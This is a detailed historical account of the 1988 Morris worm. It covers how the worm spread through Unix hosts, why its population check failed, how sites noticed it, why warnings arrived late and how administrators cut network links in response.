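# The Volunteer Response to the 1988 Morris Worm and the Founding of CERT/CC

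## The internet of 1988 and how the worm spread

The Morris worm was a self-replicating program that Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. It broke into computers that ran the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, copied itself onto them and used them to attack others. By the next morning it had reached most of the major research centres in the United States, infecting thousands of machines by most estimates and making many of them too slow to use. No organisation had the job of handling such an emergency. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and other sites analysed the worm on their own initiative and published fixes, and by the evening of Friday 4 November most sites had removed it. Within five weeks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that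 had started the network, announced a standing Computer Emergency Response Team. Years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford called the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

### A network with no manager

A host is any computer connected to the internet, from a desktop workstation to a supercomputer. In late 1988 there were about 60,000 of them. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) traces that figure to a talk Mark Lottor of SRI International gave at an engineering meeting in October 1988. Lottor (1992) later published his counts in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*: 33,000 hosts in July 1988, 56,000 in October and 80,000 the following January. He gathered them with a program that listed the hosts it found in the network's directory of names. Some sites refused to share their lists, so the totals are minimums.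 Part of the increase between July and October may come from better counting, since the program could not collect complete data until about 1988.

The hosts sat on more than 500 separate networks that shared little beyond a set of rules for addressing and routing messages. The fullest official description is *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wrote for a House subcommittee. The oldest network was ARPANET, which DARPA set up in 1969 to test packet switching, a technique that cuts a message into small pieces, sends them separately and reassembles them at the destination. By 1983 ARPANET carried so much traffic that the Defense Department moved its operational military users onto a separate network, MILNET, under the Defense Communications Agency. Gateways called mailbridges still joined the two. Both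 networks were unclassified, and the department kept its classified systems physically apart from them.

The National Science Foundation added another large network, NSFNET, in 1986 to link its six supercomputing centres. By September 1988, about 13 regional networks connected some 290 campus networks to it. The Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services also ran research networks. People used these networks mainly for electronic mail, but also to copy files and run jobs on distant supercomputers. An October 1988 estimate put the number of users at over half a million.

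No single organisation ran the whole internet. Each network had its own operations centre, and each site managed its own hosts, including their security. According to GAO, the early thinking was that sites knew best how much security they needed, and that DARPA's job was to do research, not to run a proven service. A DARPA official told the auditors that this arrangement had given the internet the flexibility to grow. Its growth from about 50 networks to over 500 in five years lends his claim some support. The five agencies that operated research networks had also met in an informal committee since the autumn of 1987, but its purpose was to coordinate research, share facilities and hold down costs.

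The person in charge of a host's security was often a researcher who managed the machine part-time. If that person noticed an attack, they had no office to report it to and no procedure to follow. According to the Defense Communications Agency's own account of November 1988, which GAO summarises, users did not know whom to tell or how, and it was unclear whether users, network operators or software vendors were responsible for protecting the network.

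### Shared software and shared trust

A Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of Unix. Many of those versions descended from BSD Unix, which the University of California, Berkeley, developed and distributed. Several manufacturers also based their own systems on it, so a mistake in one of Berkeley's programs was present at many sites.

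Such mistakes could stay in place for a long time. A vendor who learned of a flaw might send out a patch (a change to the program that removes the flaw) or might wait to fix it in the next release, which according to GAO could take six to nine months. Each site then had to install the fix, and some part-time managers did not do so or did not know how.

BSD Unix also made it easy for one computer to accept users from another. Its rsh ("remote shell") program ran a command on a distant host without asking for a password if that host listed the user's machine as trusted. Administrators kept a list of trusted machines for the whole system, and each user could keep a private one. A companion program, rexec, did the same job but required a user name and password. Sites liked the trust lists because people disliked typing passwords and remembering a different one for every machine.

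Trust between hosts had two weaknesses. A host recognised a trusted neighbour only by its network address, which an attacker can often forge, and it trusted that machine whether or not the account's owner was present. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, the final version of MIT's analysis of the worm, identify the second weakness as the one the worm used. Trust also tended to be mutual. If host A listed host B, then B quite likely listed A, so anyone who broke into A could use A's list to choose where to go next.

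### "Worm" and "virus"

Sources from 1988 call Morris's program both a worm and a virus, sometimes on the same page. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) gives the distinction that most specialists have kept. A worm runs by itself and can pass a fully working copy of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when someone runs one of them. Both words came from science fiction. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has a "tapeworm" in a computer network, and around 1980 researchers at Xerox borrowed the name for some experimental programs that moved from machine to machine doing useful work. David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* (1972) has a program named VIRUS.

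By these definitions, the November 1988 program was a worm, because it made complete copies of itself and did not modify other programs. The press called it a "virus" because viruses had been infecting personal computers for some years and reporters knew the word. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, adds that some computer people also said "virus" in the first hours, before anyone had a copy of the program to examine. GAO knew the difference but followed popular usage and called it a "virus".

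Eichin and Rochlis argued that the program was a virus. A biological virus enters a cell and makes it produce more viruses. If a running process is the computer's equivalent of a cell, then the program behaved like a virus, because it entered a host through a process already running there and made that process start a new copy. Spafford replied that a term for computer professionals should not require an advanced degree in biology. His term, "worm", became the usual one.

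### How one copy made the next

When a copy of the worm started on a host, it first collected addresses of other machines. It read the host's routing tables to find gateways, the computers that connect one network to another. It also read the lists of trusted hosts and the files in which users had forwarded their mail to accounts elsewhere, and it generated likely addresses on nearby networks. It then shuffled its lists so that two copies on the same machine would tend to go after different targets.

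The worm tried up to three direct routes into each target in a fixed order and stopped at the first that worked. It tried rsh first, which succeeded if the target trusted the infected host.

If rsh failed, the worm tried fingerd, the program that answered queries about a host's users, such as a person's full name. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for the incoming query and read it with a standard library routine that never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes spilled into neighbouring memory and overwrote the address to which the program should return after finishing its current task. The new address pointed inside the worm's message, so when fingerd finished that task, the computer executed the instructions there, which opened a command interpreter for the worm. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The worm's version worked only on VAX computers, made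 by Digital Equipment Corporation, running the 4.3 release of BSD Unix. On Sun machines it merely crashed fingerd. Investigators needed most of Thursday to work out this method.

The last direct route was sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail on most Unix hosts. Its debugging option let a tester put commands in place of the recipient's address, and the receiving machine would run them. This was useful for testing because sendmail was notoriously hard to configure, and many vendors and administrators left the option on. The worm opened what looked like an ordinary mail connection, switched on debugging and had its message run as a program. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people had told Berkeley about the option at the time of an earlier release, but the next release and Sun's versions still came with it enabled. Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, was among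 the sites that had made a specific effort to disable it.

Between these attempts the worm tried to guess the passwords of the host's users. Unix stored passwords only in encrypted form, but in a file that anyone on the machine could read. The worm could therefore encrypt a guess and compare the result with the file without attempting to log in, and so without leaving a trace in the security logs. It tried an empty password, the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's first and last names. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words, and then the dictionary stored on the machine. An earlier study had found that simple guesses of the first kind could open up to 30 percent of accounts, and after the worm some sites told Spafford that this approach had quickly broken more than half of theirs. Once it had a password, the worm looked for other hosts where the same person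 had an account and tried the password there through rexec.

However the worm got in, it first sent only a small bootstrap program, 99 lines of C source code that the target's own compiler made runnable. The bootstrap then connected back to the infecting host, identified itself with a number that the infecting copy had just issued, and fetched three files. Two were versions of the main program, one for the VAX and one for the Sun-3. The third was the bootstrap's own source code, for use on the next victim. The target tried the two versions in turn until one ran. Eichin and Rochlis call the bootstrap a "grappling hook", a fair description of a small program used to pull in a larger one. Neither version would run on any other type of computer, and Ohio State University, whose known machines were all of other types, escaped infection.

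The new copy then hid itself by taking the name "sh", after the Unix command interpreter, so that it would not stand out in a list of running programs. It read its files into memory, encrypted them there and deleted them from the disk. It also turned off core dumps, the copies of memory that Unix saves for inspection when a program crashes. About every three minutes it started a duplicate of itself and ended the original, which gave it a new process number and reset its record of processor time. All the text inside the program was disguised, but only weakly, and Eichin and Rochlis judged that this delayed the analysis only briefly.

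The worm spread quickly and without human help. Spafford pieced together a chronology from mail and logs. The worm started at about five or six in the evening, Eastern time. It reached a gateway machine at Berkeley at 10:04, the University of Maryland by 10:54 and the University of Utah at 11:49. Princeton's main computer was infected at 12:21 a.m. and crashed under the load. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California followed at 1:05, and Purdue at about four.

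### One copy in seven

A program that spreads in this way keeps returning to hosts it has already infected. Each copy of the worm kept its own list of the machines it had infected and did not share it, so other copies would still target those machines. Morris had foreseen this. Soon after it started, a new copy checked for another copy on the same machine by trying to connect to a preset internal port. If another copy answered, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which one would quit.

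But one copy in seven skipped the check, so it never looked for other copies, never answered them and never quit. Spafford found the rule in the decompiled code, in a routine that did nothing "with a probability of 1 in 7", and called these copies immortal. Eichin and Rochlis describe the same "one-in-seven chance". An early draft of the MIT paper mistakenly gives one in fifteen. In both finished analyses, that figure belongs to another routine, which tried about one time in fifteen to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, perhaps to cast suspicion on people there. That routine had a bug and sent nothing.

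According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris made the exception because he worried that administrators would protect their machines with a decoy program that answered "yes, there is already a copy here" to every new arrival. The decoy would fail if some copies ignored the answer. The court describes the rule as duplication on every seventh "yes", whereas in the code each copy makes a random draw after it arrives, with much the same effect.

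If 70 copies arrive at one host overnight, on average 10 of them (70 × 1/7) skip the check and stay. The other 60 detect one another and are eliminated by coin tosses until one remains. The host therefore ends up with ten more copies than the one Morris wanted. The standard deviation is about three copies, and the chance that none of the 70 would skip the check is roughly one in 50,000. Even at the draft's rate of one in fifteen, 70 arrivals would leave nearly five extra copies.

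A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts through fingerd alone, all from Cornell, between midnight and half past seven. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 immortal copies would have been running there by morning. The Second Circuit said Morris underestimated how often a computer would be asked whether it already had a copy. He had also counted on shutdowns to clear out stray copies, but a typical machine went down only once every week or two, and the worm spread too fast for that to help.

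The example also understates the problem, because it assumes that the check worked, and often it did not. If several copies started on a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, none of them found an existing copy. One took the listening port, and the others hit an error and never checked again. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, with the same result. Extra copies slowed the machine further, which made the check more likely to fail. Even a copy that lost its coin toss did not stop at once. It first tried the obvious passwords for every user on the host and then at least ten words from its built-in list, so copies that were going to quit still overlapped for a good while.

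The analysts weighed these faults somewhat differently. In 1991 Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was "likely the primary cause" of the overloading. His first report had also blamed the worm's main loop, which on many passes made each copy infect another machine on its local network, so the number of copies there could grow exponentially. Eichin and Rochlis focused more on the timing errors. No one measured how many of the surplus copies came from each fault, and it cannot be worked out from the available figures.

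In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley recorded the worm's effect on a VAX 8600, the central computer of his department at the University of Utah. He measured it by the load average, the average number of jobs waiting to run over the past minute. The load average was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour of the evening. Users noticed the delay at 5, and the machine was drastically slow above 20.

| Minutes after infection | State of the Utah machine |
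|---|---|
| 32 | Load average 5 |
| 52 | Load average 7 |
| 72 | Load average 16 |
| 77 | 100 runnable processes, the system's maximum; machine unusable |
| 91 | An administrator, Jeff Forys, kills the copies |
| 112 | Load average back up to 27 |
| 120 | Forys shuts the machine down |
| 152 | Load average 37, although Forys is killing copies continuously |

The rows after minute 91 show that killing the copies or restarting the machine helped for only a few minutes, because infected neighbouring machines kept sending new copies through security holes that were still open.

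Reinfection defeated Morris's efforts to conceal the worm. Almost any administrator would have missed one extra process named "sh", but not dozens of them on a machine that took minutes to respond. Eichin and Rochlis regard reinfection as critical to the worm's "failure", because the load led people to notice it and fight back. If the worm's check for existing infections had worked, the same program could have gone unnoticed on the same hosts for much longer.

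### Robert Tappan Morris

Morris had studied as an undergraduate at Harvard and held various computing jobs before he entered Cornell's doctoral programme in the autumn of 1988. His father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency. Morris began work on the worm in October. Eichin and Rochlis report that Cornell's mail logs, which an analyst from his father's centre later examined, show tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October onwards. The Second Circuit found that he released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin at Cornell. Accounts from 1988 disagree about which machine came first, because the Cornell logs show the program running there just after five o'clock.

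According to the court's summary, Morris's stated aim was to demonstrate the networks' poor security by exploiting the defects he had found. He meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention or taking up much computing time. The worm's population check supports part of this, since someone who did not care about overloading machines would not have written one. Spafford, who thought the programming mediocre, attributed the overload to a lack of understanding, not indifference. The concealment is harder to reconcile with a demonstration, since an unnoticed worm would have shown nothing until Morris revealed it. By 1989, according to Reynolds, the community had split between people who thought the worm had escaped during a test and people who thought Morris had released it on purpose to make a point. The appeals court's account fits a deliberate release whose speed he misjudged.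 When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message on how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help.

A federal jury convicted Morris under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 that applied to anyone who intentionally gained access to certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. In May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

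On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended to cause harm as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so his wish to do no damage was no defence. Morris also argued that he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and had therefore at most exceeded his authorisation. The judges answered that he had not used sendmail or fingerd for anything close to their intended purpose, and that the worm had guessed passwords to enter machines where he had no account. They upheld the conviction in 1991. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Spafford (1994) noted in a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list.

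## How sites noticed the worm and why warnings arrived late

Nobody seems to have noticed the worm during its first four hours. The fullest joint chronology is in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which records an 8 November meeting of researchers and officials. Its first entry lists Cornell as detecting the worm at 5 pm, but that time comes from mail logs the centre's analyst read afterwards. Eichin and Rochlis add that the worm reached a second Cornell machine at 5:04.

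The first known sightings came at about nine o'clock, at Stanford University and the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica. By then the worm had appeared at more than a dozen major sites, according to *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*, a memorandum to DARPA's director (Scherlis, 1988). The table below combines the main accounts and converts them to Eastern time. Some times are approximate because clocks drifted and machines crashed.

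| Eastern time | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5:02 pm | Cornell | Mail logs record the worm; nobody notices |
| About 9:00 pm | Stanford and RAND | First sightings |
| Soon after 10:04 pm | Berkeley | Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley notice an unusual load on a gateway machine |
| After 10:00 pm | MIT Media Lab | Pascal Chesnais sees stray processes and suspects a local fault |
| Thursday, 2:00 am | Harvard | Staff detect the worm |
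| 2:00 to 3:30 am | Lawrence Livermore | A response team assembles and begins its analysis |
| 2:28 am | Berkeley | Peter Yee posts the first general warning |
| 3:00 am | Army Ballistic Research Laboratory | Staff see one of their hosts attacking others |
| 3:34 am | Harvard | Andy Sudduth posts an anonymous warning |
| About 4:00 am | MIT Project Athena | Richard Basch sees one odd error message and ignores it |
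| 4:51 am | MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Chris Hanson reports hours of strange connection attempts |
| 5:00 am | Defense Communications Agency | Clifford Stoll alerts the network operations centres |

Livermore's times are the least certain. Its security force called laboratory officials "just before midnight", but the account does not give a time zone. Midnight in California (3 am Eastern) fits best, because the chronology puts the first attack on Livermore at 1:05 am Eastern and the start of the analysis at 3:30. But Eichin and Rochlis say the team was already assembling by two.

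### What people saw

The first signs looked like ordinary trouble. At the Media Lab, Chesnais took the worm for "a local runaway program". His group killed the unexpected command interpreters and compilers, everything seemed normal, and they went out for dinner and ice cream. They worked out only later that the program was arriving by mail.

The error message Basch saw at Project Athena meant that a development machine had filled one of its internal tables. He had a project to finish for a laboratory course and did not think a single message was worth interrupting it. When he came back to his workstation later that morning, he found many copies of the message and logins from old accounts that should have been deleted long before. The machine was so slow that he gave up after getting one line of output from a command that lists network connections. That line showed the machine trying to log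 in to a gateway that did not run Unix.

Heavy load revealed the worm but also kept people from reading warnings about it. At 7:30 am, Spafford couldn't read his mail, which included a warning from Keith Bostic of Berkeley, because Purdue's machines were overloaded. He suspected a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart. He read the warning at 8:18 and forwarded it to two large electronic forums and more than 30 administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. Peter Neumann of SRI International, who edited a mailing list on the hazards of computing, published several early reports that evening. In one of them, in *RISKS DIGEST 7.69* (Neumann, 1988), Spafford wrote that some machines had run out of memory and table space, so nobody could log in to see what was wrong.

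Scherlis told DARPA's director that casual users could easily detect a large infection from a machine's performance, but not a small one. The logs held other signs. Before attacking a machine, the worm often opened a remote login connection and closed it immediately to test whether the machine would accept one. The target's login program then recorded an error. The Media Lab's log shows many of these errors from 9:48 pm, before Chesnais noticed anything. Anyone who happened to read them would have been alerted to the attack but could not have traced it from the entries, which gave the time but not the attacking machine's address.

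SRI noticed the worm partly through its records, which showed unusual commands and far too many entries. A team there was building a program to detect intrusions as they happened, and its members thought an improved version would have caught the worm from signs such as fingerd running a compiler, which it would not normally do. They made this judgement after the event and did not test it, but the signs they listed were present on infected hosts whether or not the load was high.

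### What the network monitors could see

The Defense Communications Agency's monitoring centres received constant information on the state of ARPANET and MILNET but detected nothing unusual. The agency's representatives told the post-mortem meeting that the worm's spread "appeared to be routine host activity", and that it was not unusual for one or several hosts to go down.

Warnings arrived late largely because the worm travelled in the kinds of traffic that the network carried every day. A centre that tracked whether hosts and lines were working could not tell an infected message from a legitimate one, or tell what had crashed a host. To recognise an attack, someone had to look inside an affected host or notice that many sites were reporting the same trouble.

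The agency relied on telephone calls for the second of these, and by its own account it received none until early Thursday. Stoll, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, alerted the operations centres at 5:00 am, and the University of Pittsburgh notified the MILNET centre 15 minutes later. That was eight hours after the sightings at Stanford and RAND. Stoll estimated that the worm had infected about 1,000 hosts by four o'clock, while Scherlis thought it had passed that number by midnight. Neither figure is based on a count, but by either one the worm was already a national problem when the operators heard about it.

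### Peter Yee's message

Peter Yee worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, but that night he was at Berkeley with Bostic, Karels and Lapsley. He sent his warning to TCP-IP, a mailing list for people who worked on the internet's communication rules. Yee (1988) wrote in *Internet VIRUS alert* that the program had hit Berkeley, the University of California at San Diego, Livermore, Stanford and NASA Ames. He explained that it entered through the mail system, compiled itself and used the lists of trusted hosts. He could suggest only turning off mail and four other network services. He also gave a Berkeley telephone number for himself, Lapsley and a colleague, Kurt Pires.

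Eichin and Rochlis time this message at 2:28 am on Wednesday, an obvious slip for Thursday. The National Computer Security Center puts it at 11:28 pm on Wednesday, exactly three hours earlier. That is the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, which suggests a conversion error. Seeley, whose chronology is in Pacific time, gives 11:28 pm, or 2:28 am Eastern. A reply added to the Usenet archive in 2011 quotes the original as sent at 3:28 pm in a time zone eight hours ahead of Universal Time, which is also 2:28 am Eastern.

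The contents of Yee's message also show that he could not have sent it at the earlier time. He listed Livermore among the victims, and the centre's own chronology puts the worm's attack on Livermore at 1:05 am. He also described the attack through sendmail, which the Berkeley group did not work out until about 11:40 pm Eastern.

The papers from the meeting suggest how the error arose. Lapsley's slide lists Yee's message at 8:28 pm Pacific, and a draft chronology by Jon Rochlis lists it at 8:28 pm Eastern. Someone probably mistook 11:28 pm Pacific for an Eastern time and subtracted three hours to convert it to Pacific. The centre's editors then added three hours to Lapsley's figure to get 11:28 pm Eastern. The finished MIT paper has the right time. Spafford's chronology is ten minutes off at 2:38, perhaps because of a copying mistake.

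A similar slip may explain why the centre lists the infection of RAND at 6:30 pm Eastern. Seeley puts the first infection there at 6:24 pm Pacific, almost three hours later.

The first general warning came nearly five and a half hours after the sightings at Stanford and RAND, not the two and a half hours implied by the centre's timing. Most administrators in the East were asleep by then.

### Andy Sudduth's message

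The second warning came indirectly from Morris. *Harvard Had First Chance To Stop Damaging 'Virus'* (Sunder, 1988), an article in the student newspaper, reported that Morris telephoned two friends at Harvard's Aiken Computation Laboratory, systems analyst Andy Sudduth and graduate student Paul Graham, early on Thursday morning. Morris asked Sudduth to tell users how to contain the program. According to Sudduth, Morris could not send the message himself because the worm had disabled his computer at Cornell.

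Sudduth's posting said that there might be a virus loose on the internet and gave three steps for stopping it:

- Turn off fingerd, or repair it so that incoming text could not overwrite the program's working memory.
- Make sure that sendmail did not include the debugging command.
- Turn off the service that answered rexec.

This was better advice than anyone else could have given at 3:34 am. Nobody outside Morris's circle is known to have understood the fingerd attack by then, and Rochlis remarked in a draft that only the program's originator could have known so much. The steps covered all of the worm's routes into a machine except rsh between hosts that trusted each other.

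Sudduth hid his identity by connecting from a Harvard terminal directly to the mail program of a computer at Brown University and typing a false sender address. Mike Patton, who managed the network at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, noticed that the last line of the message was a mistyped "quit" followed by three delete characters. The Brown machine had included the attempted correction in the text, which often happened when people forged mail by hand.

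Each machine that handles a message adds the arrival time to the header. Eichin and Rochlis print the header of the copy that reached Project Athena. They report that the message was delayed for 20 hours at the relay of CSNET, a network for computer science departments, and took another six hours to reach MIT. The National Computer Security Center also reports a total delay of 26 hours, but the times in the header add up to almost twice that.

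| Machine receiving the message | Time in the header | Eastern time | Time since previous stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine at Brown | Thursday 3 November, 03:34:46 EST | Thursday, 3:34 am | |
| Second machine at Brown | Thursday 3 November, 03:47:19 EST | Thursday, 3:47 am | 13 minutes |
| CSNET relay | Thursday 3 November, 3:47 EST | Thursday, 3:47 am | Under a minute |
| SRI, which distributed the list | Friday 4 November, 23:23:24 PST | Saturday, 2:23 am | 46 hours 36 minutes |
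| MIT Project Athena | Saturday 5 November, 05:59:13 EST | Saturday, 5:59 am | 3 hours 36 minutes |

The whole journey took 50 hours and 24 minutes. The lower figure probably comes from reading the clock times without the dates or time zones. From 3:47 to 23:23 is 19 hours and 36 minutes, and from 23:23 to 5:59 the next morning is 6 hours and 36 minutes, which makes about 26 hours in total. Ignoring the dates drops a day, which accounts for the rest. Ignoring the time zones adds three hours to the wait at MIT's end and takes three hours off the wait at the relay, so it doesn't change the total.

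Other evidence supports the longer figure. Seeley says that delivery took almost two days because the CSNET relay was shut down to fight the worm. Spafford says it took "well over 24 hours" and blames heavy loads on machines and the network. A single stop of more than 46 hours is better explained by a shutdown than by general congestion. The MIT group finished reconstructing the worm's code a full day before the warning reached Project Athena.

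Sudduth gave the student newspaper a different account. According to Sunder, he said he sent the message only to Harvard users because he did not know how serious the problem was. But the newspaper quotes the same closing words as the public posting, and on Saturday afternoon Sudduth told the TCP-IP list that the anonymous warning was his. He may have sent it both to Harvard users and publicly. The warning also came too late at Harvard, where the worm was already slowing machines.

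Prompt delivery might not have been enough, because a careful administrator had reason to hesitate before changing a mail system on the message's instructions. They were anonymous, came from an invented address, and ended with "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax."

### Edward Wang's unread mail

At 8:07 am Eastern on Thursday, just after five in California, Edward Wang of Berkeley independently worked out the fingerd attack and mailed his explanation to Karels. Seeley and Spafford report that the message went unnoticed for 12 hours or more. Eichin and Rochlis say Karels did not read it until the crisis had passed.

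None of them explains why, but the circumstances suggest that a colleague's mail could easily have sat unread. Karels's group had been fighting the worm since the previous evening. Berkeley's annual Unix workshop opened that morning, with about 40 important administrators and supporters in town, and Bostic spent much of the day answering calls from others around the country. The people at the centre of the response were talking to each other in crowded offices and by telephone.

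By a little after eight on Thursday morning, two people had written messages explaining how the worm entered through fingerd, but one message was stuck at the CSNET relay and the other was in Karels's mailbox. Administrators kept repairing only sendmail, and at 2:50 pm Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines running the repaired version. Programmers at MIT and Purdue rediscovered the fingerd attack at about six that evening. A mailer error kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the campus, but MIT telephoned Berkeley.

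### Telephones and acquaintances

Mail arrived late even when someone was there to read it. The warning that Spafford forwarded at 8:18 am reached the University of Maryland at nine that night. Stoll's account of the attack, with a header time of 6:46 am, came out in Neumann's digest at 6:52 pm. Some of the delay came from sites that had shut off their mail or network connections to protect themselves.

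People therefore used the telephone. Stoll had spoken to system managers on both coasts before he wrote his account. Two graduate students at MIT, Mark Reinhold and Tim Shepard, called Yee several times and eventually reached Lapsley, who told them what Berkeley knew. On Thursday afternoon another MIT group called Milo Medin at NASA and learned much of what was in the electronic warnings, which many in the group had not yet seen. Medin forwarded the warnings to Yee and the Berkeley group. Livermore stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone and handed employees a memorandum at its three entrance gates.

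The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory coordinated its work in the same way. Muuss's *Post-Mortem of 3-Nov ARPANET Incident* (1988) lists eight people its staff worked with through the night, including Stoll, Bostic, Yee, two MILNET monitors and an Army captain at the Pentagon. According to the centre's chronology, the laboratory heard of the attack at 9 pm, but the worm still entered one of its hosts at 11:45, when nobody could yet have told the staff which programs to turn off.

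Scherlis reported that programmers at different sites shared their findings hourly. This may have been true of people who already knew each other, but Stoll's colleagues complained of poor coordination and of losing touch with disconnected sites. Los Alamos National Laboratory first heard about the worm at 9 am Eastern from Energy Department headquarters, which Livermore had told at 5:30. Los Alamos staff found most of the information they received inaccurate, partly because it passed between people without technical training. Harvard's first formal notice came from the National Science Foundation on Thursday, after Harvard staff had found the worm and Morris had telephoned Sudduth.

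Don Alvarez of MIT told the post-mortem meeting that most system managers knew no security professionals they could call. In 1988 the worm could slow email but not affect the telephone lines. Alvarez called safe use of telephones "essential" and warned that networks carrying both voice and data would make a clean-up harder and more dangerous.

### The hoax of May 1988

Scherlis wrote that many of the procedures DARPA staff followed in November came from their experience with a virus hoax on 13 May 1988, when rumours of an imminent attack set off "tremendous" defensive activity. He did not describe the rumours, but the date suggests a scare about Sun Microsystems computers.

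At about noon on Thursday, California time, a story began to circulate that Sun's version of Unix contained a "time-bomb", hidden code that would go off on Friday the 13th. About three and a half hours later, Platt (1988) reported in *ALERT* that two members of Sun's technical support staff had just told him they had run extensive experiments and found no sign of such code. One of them had already spoken to at least 30 people about the story.

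On Friday, after the denial, Merritt (1988) announced in *Unix virus strikes Murray Hill* that a virus had devastated Sun workstations at Bell Labs in New Jersey. He later apologised for being "careless and irresponsible" and conceded that there had apparently been no attack. Kennedy (1988), under the same title, replied sarcastically that worry had kept him awake for days.

The false alarm in May spread in an afternoon while the network was working normally, but in November the worm and the defences against it delayed accurate warnings for hours or days. The hoax had given DARPA's staff a reason to decide whom to contact and how to check a report, but it did not provide a number for the rest of the internet to call. Scherlis credits DARPA's close ties with researchers for its ability to connect groups and follow events once the worm appeared. He does not say which procedures came from the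 May hoax, so it is hard to tell how much that experience helped.

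## Why sites cut mail and network links, and what it cost

Some administrators began shutting down services before anyone had published a warning. Berkeley turned off sendmail, fingerd and other services on its machines at about midnight Eastern time, two and a half hours before Peter Yee's warning. By noon on Thursday the MIT Media Lab had sealed off its building, Livermore and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had left the internet, and the Defense Communications Agency had closed the gateways between ARPANET and MILNET. These shutdowns delayed warnings and repairs, but the people who ordered them had sensible reasons at the time.

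### Why people wanted to disconnect

At Utah and elsewhere, machines cleared of the worm were infected again. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm got into one Sun workstation, partly through a guest account with a weak password, and spread to every other host there. The staff tried for some time to remove it, but their machines kept reinfecting each other. At about 11 am on Thursday, they called Dan Geer of Project Athena for help.

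According to the National Computer Security Center, Livermore's team installed Berkeley's sendmail repair on a VAX at about 6:30 am on Thursday and reconnected the machine to test the repair. The worm got back in, so Livermore knew that the only published repair was not enough, though nobody there knew why.

Mail was the first route people identified, so many turned it off first. At 3:10 am Pascal Chesnais of the Media Lab posted a notice, which Eichin and Rochlis reproduce, saying that the laboratory would neither accept mail from outside nor send any out. Chesnais saw that this would also stop a fix from arriving by mail, so the cutoff would last until someone found a way to kill the program and to tell everyone how "without using email".

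People's guesses about the worm grew worse as the day went on. On Thursday afternoon, Milo Medin of NASA told an MIT group that it seemed to attack network services at random and swamp them with input. The group wondered whether it was trying every service in turn through some unknown flaw common to them all. This theory was wrong, but anyone who believed it had little reason to think that turning off mail alone would protect a machine.

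Nobody yet knew whether the worm was harmless, and Spafford recalls a common fear that it was altering system files or destroying information while people looked for a cure. Ruling this out took skill. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, Tim Shepard reloaded part of one machine's system from tape to get software he could trust, then modified a search program to show when each file had actually last changed. By 1 pm on Thursday, he and Jim Fulton had established that the worm had changed no files on one computer. A site that could not do this had to either stay online and risk its data or go offline and lose some working time.

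Staff at the Ballistic Research Laboratory told the post-mortem meeting that they had to be very conservative about security because they were designing most of the Army's weapons for the year 2000. At the Media Lab, the worm was using up computer time that people needed for their work, and they could manage without the network for a while.

### What people switched off

Stopping sendmail was the mildest measure. The host stayed on the network and its users could still log in to other machines, but they could not send or receive mail.

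Some sites turned off equipment. At about 8 am on Thursday, Mark Reinhold, a graduate student, began turning off network equipment at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. This also disconnected people whose computers did not run Unix and could not catch the worm, and they complained. At about 11:15 he and Stan Zanarotti turned the equipment back on and unplugged the Unix machines instead. The worm had reached DARPA's computer science office at about midnight. The office disabled its network connections overnight and powered down its machines in the morning. Scherlis reported that the machines were running and back on the network within 18 hours of the infection.

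A department could also close the gateway between its building and the rest of the campus. MIT's mathematics department did this at 10:15 am on Thursday, after Ray Hirschfeld found the worm on its Sun workstations, and reopened the gateway five hours later. The Media Lab's gateway first went down at 11:40 pm on Wednesday and was back up by 3 am. That outage may not have been deliberate, since an early MIT draft says the lab recognised the worm only after midnight. At about 11:30 on Thursday morning, Chesnais asked the campus network group to isolate the whole building, and it stayed isolated until 2:30 pm on Friday. The draft gives the time of his request as 11:30 pm, which would shorten the isolation from 27 hours to 15, but the finished paper lists the request among the morning's events.

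At about 4 am on Thursday, officials at Livermore began to consider disconnecting the laboratory from the internet altogether. They did so at 4:48, nearly four hours after the worm first attacked. They also took down internal networks to stop the worm spreading inside. Later that day they explained the repairs to a meeting of 300 people. They restarted the internal networks at 3 pm, which got people back to work on local machines, but kept the laboratory protected from outside attack until they rejoined the internet at noon on Friday.

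NASA's Ames Research Center also disconnected, though Scherlis gives no times. By about noon on Thursday, Boston University had cut its external links and told MIT. At 10 am, the Energy Department's headquarters advised disconnecting the department's seven ARPANET hosts from the network.

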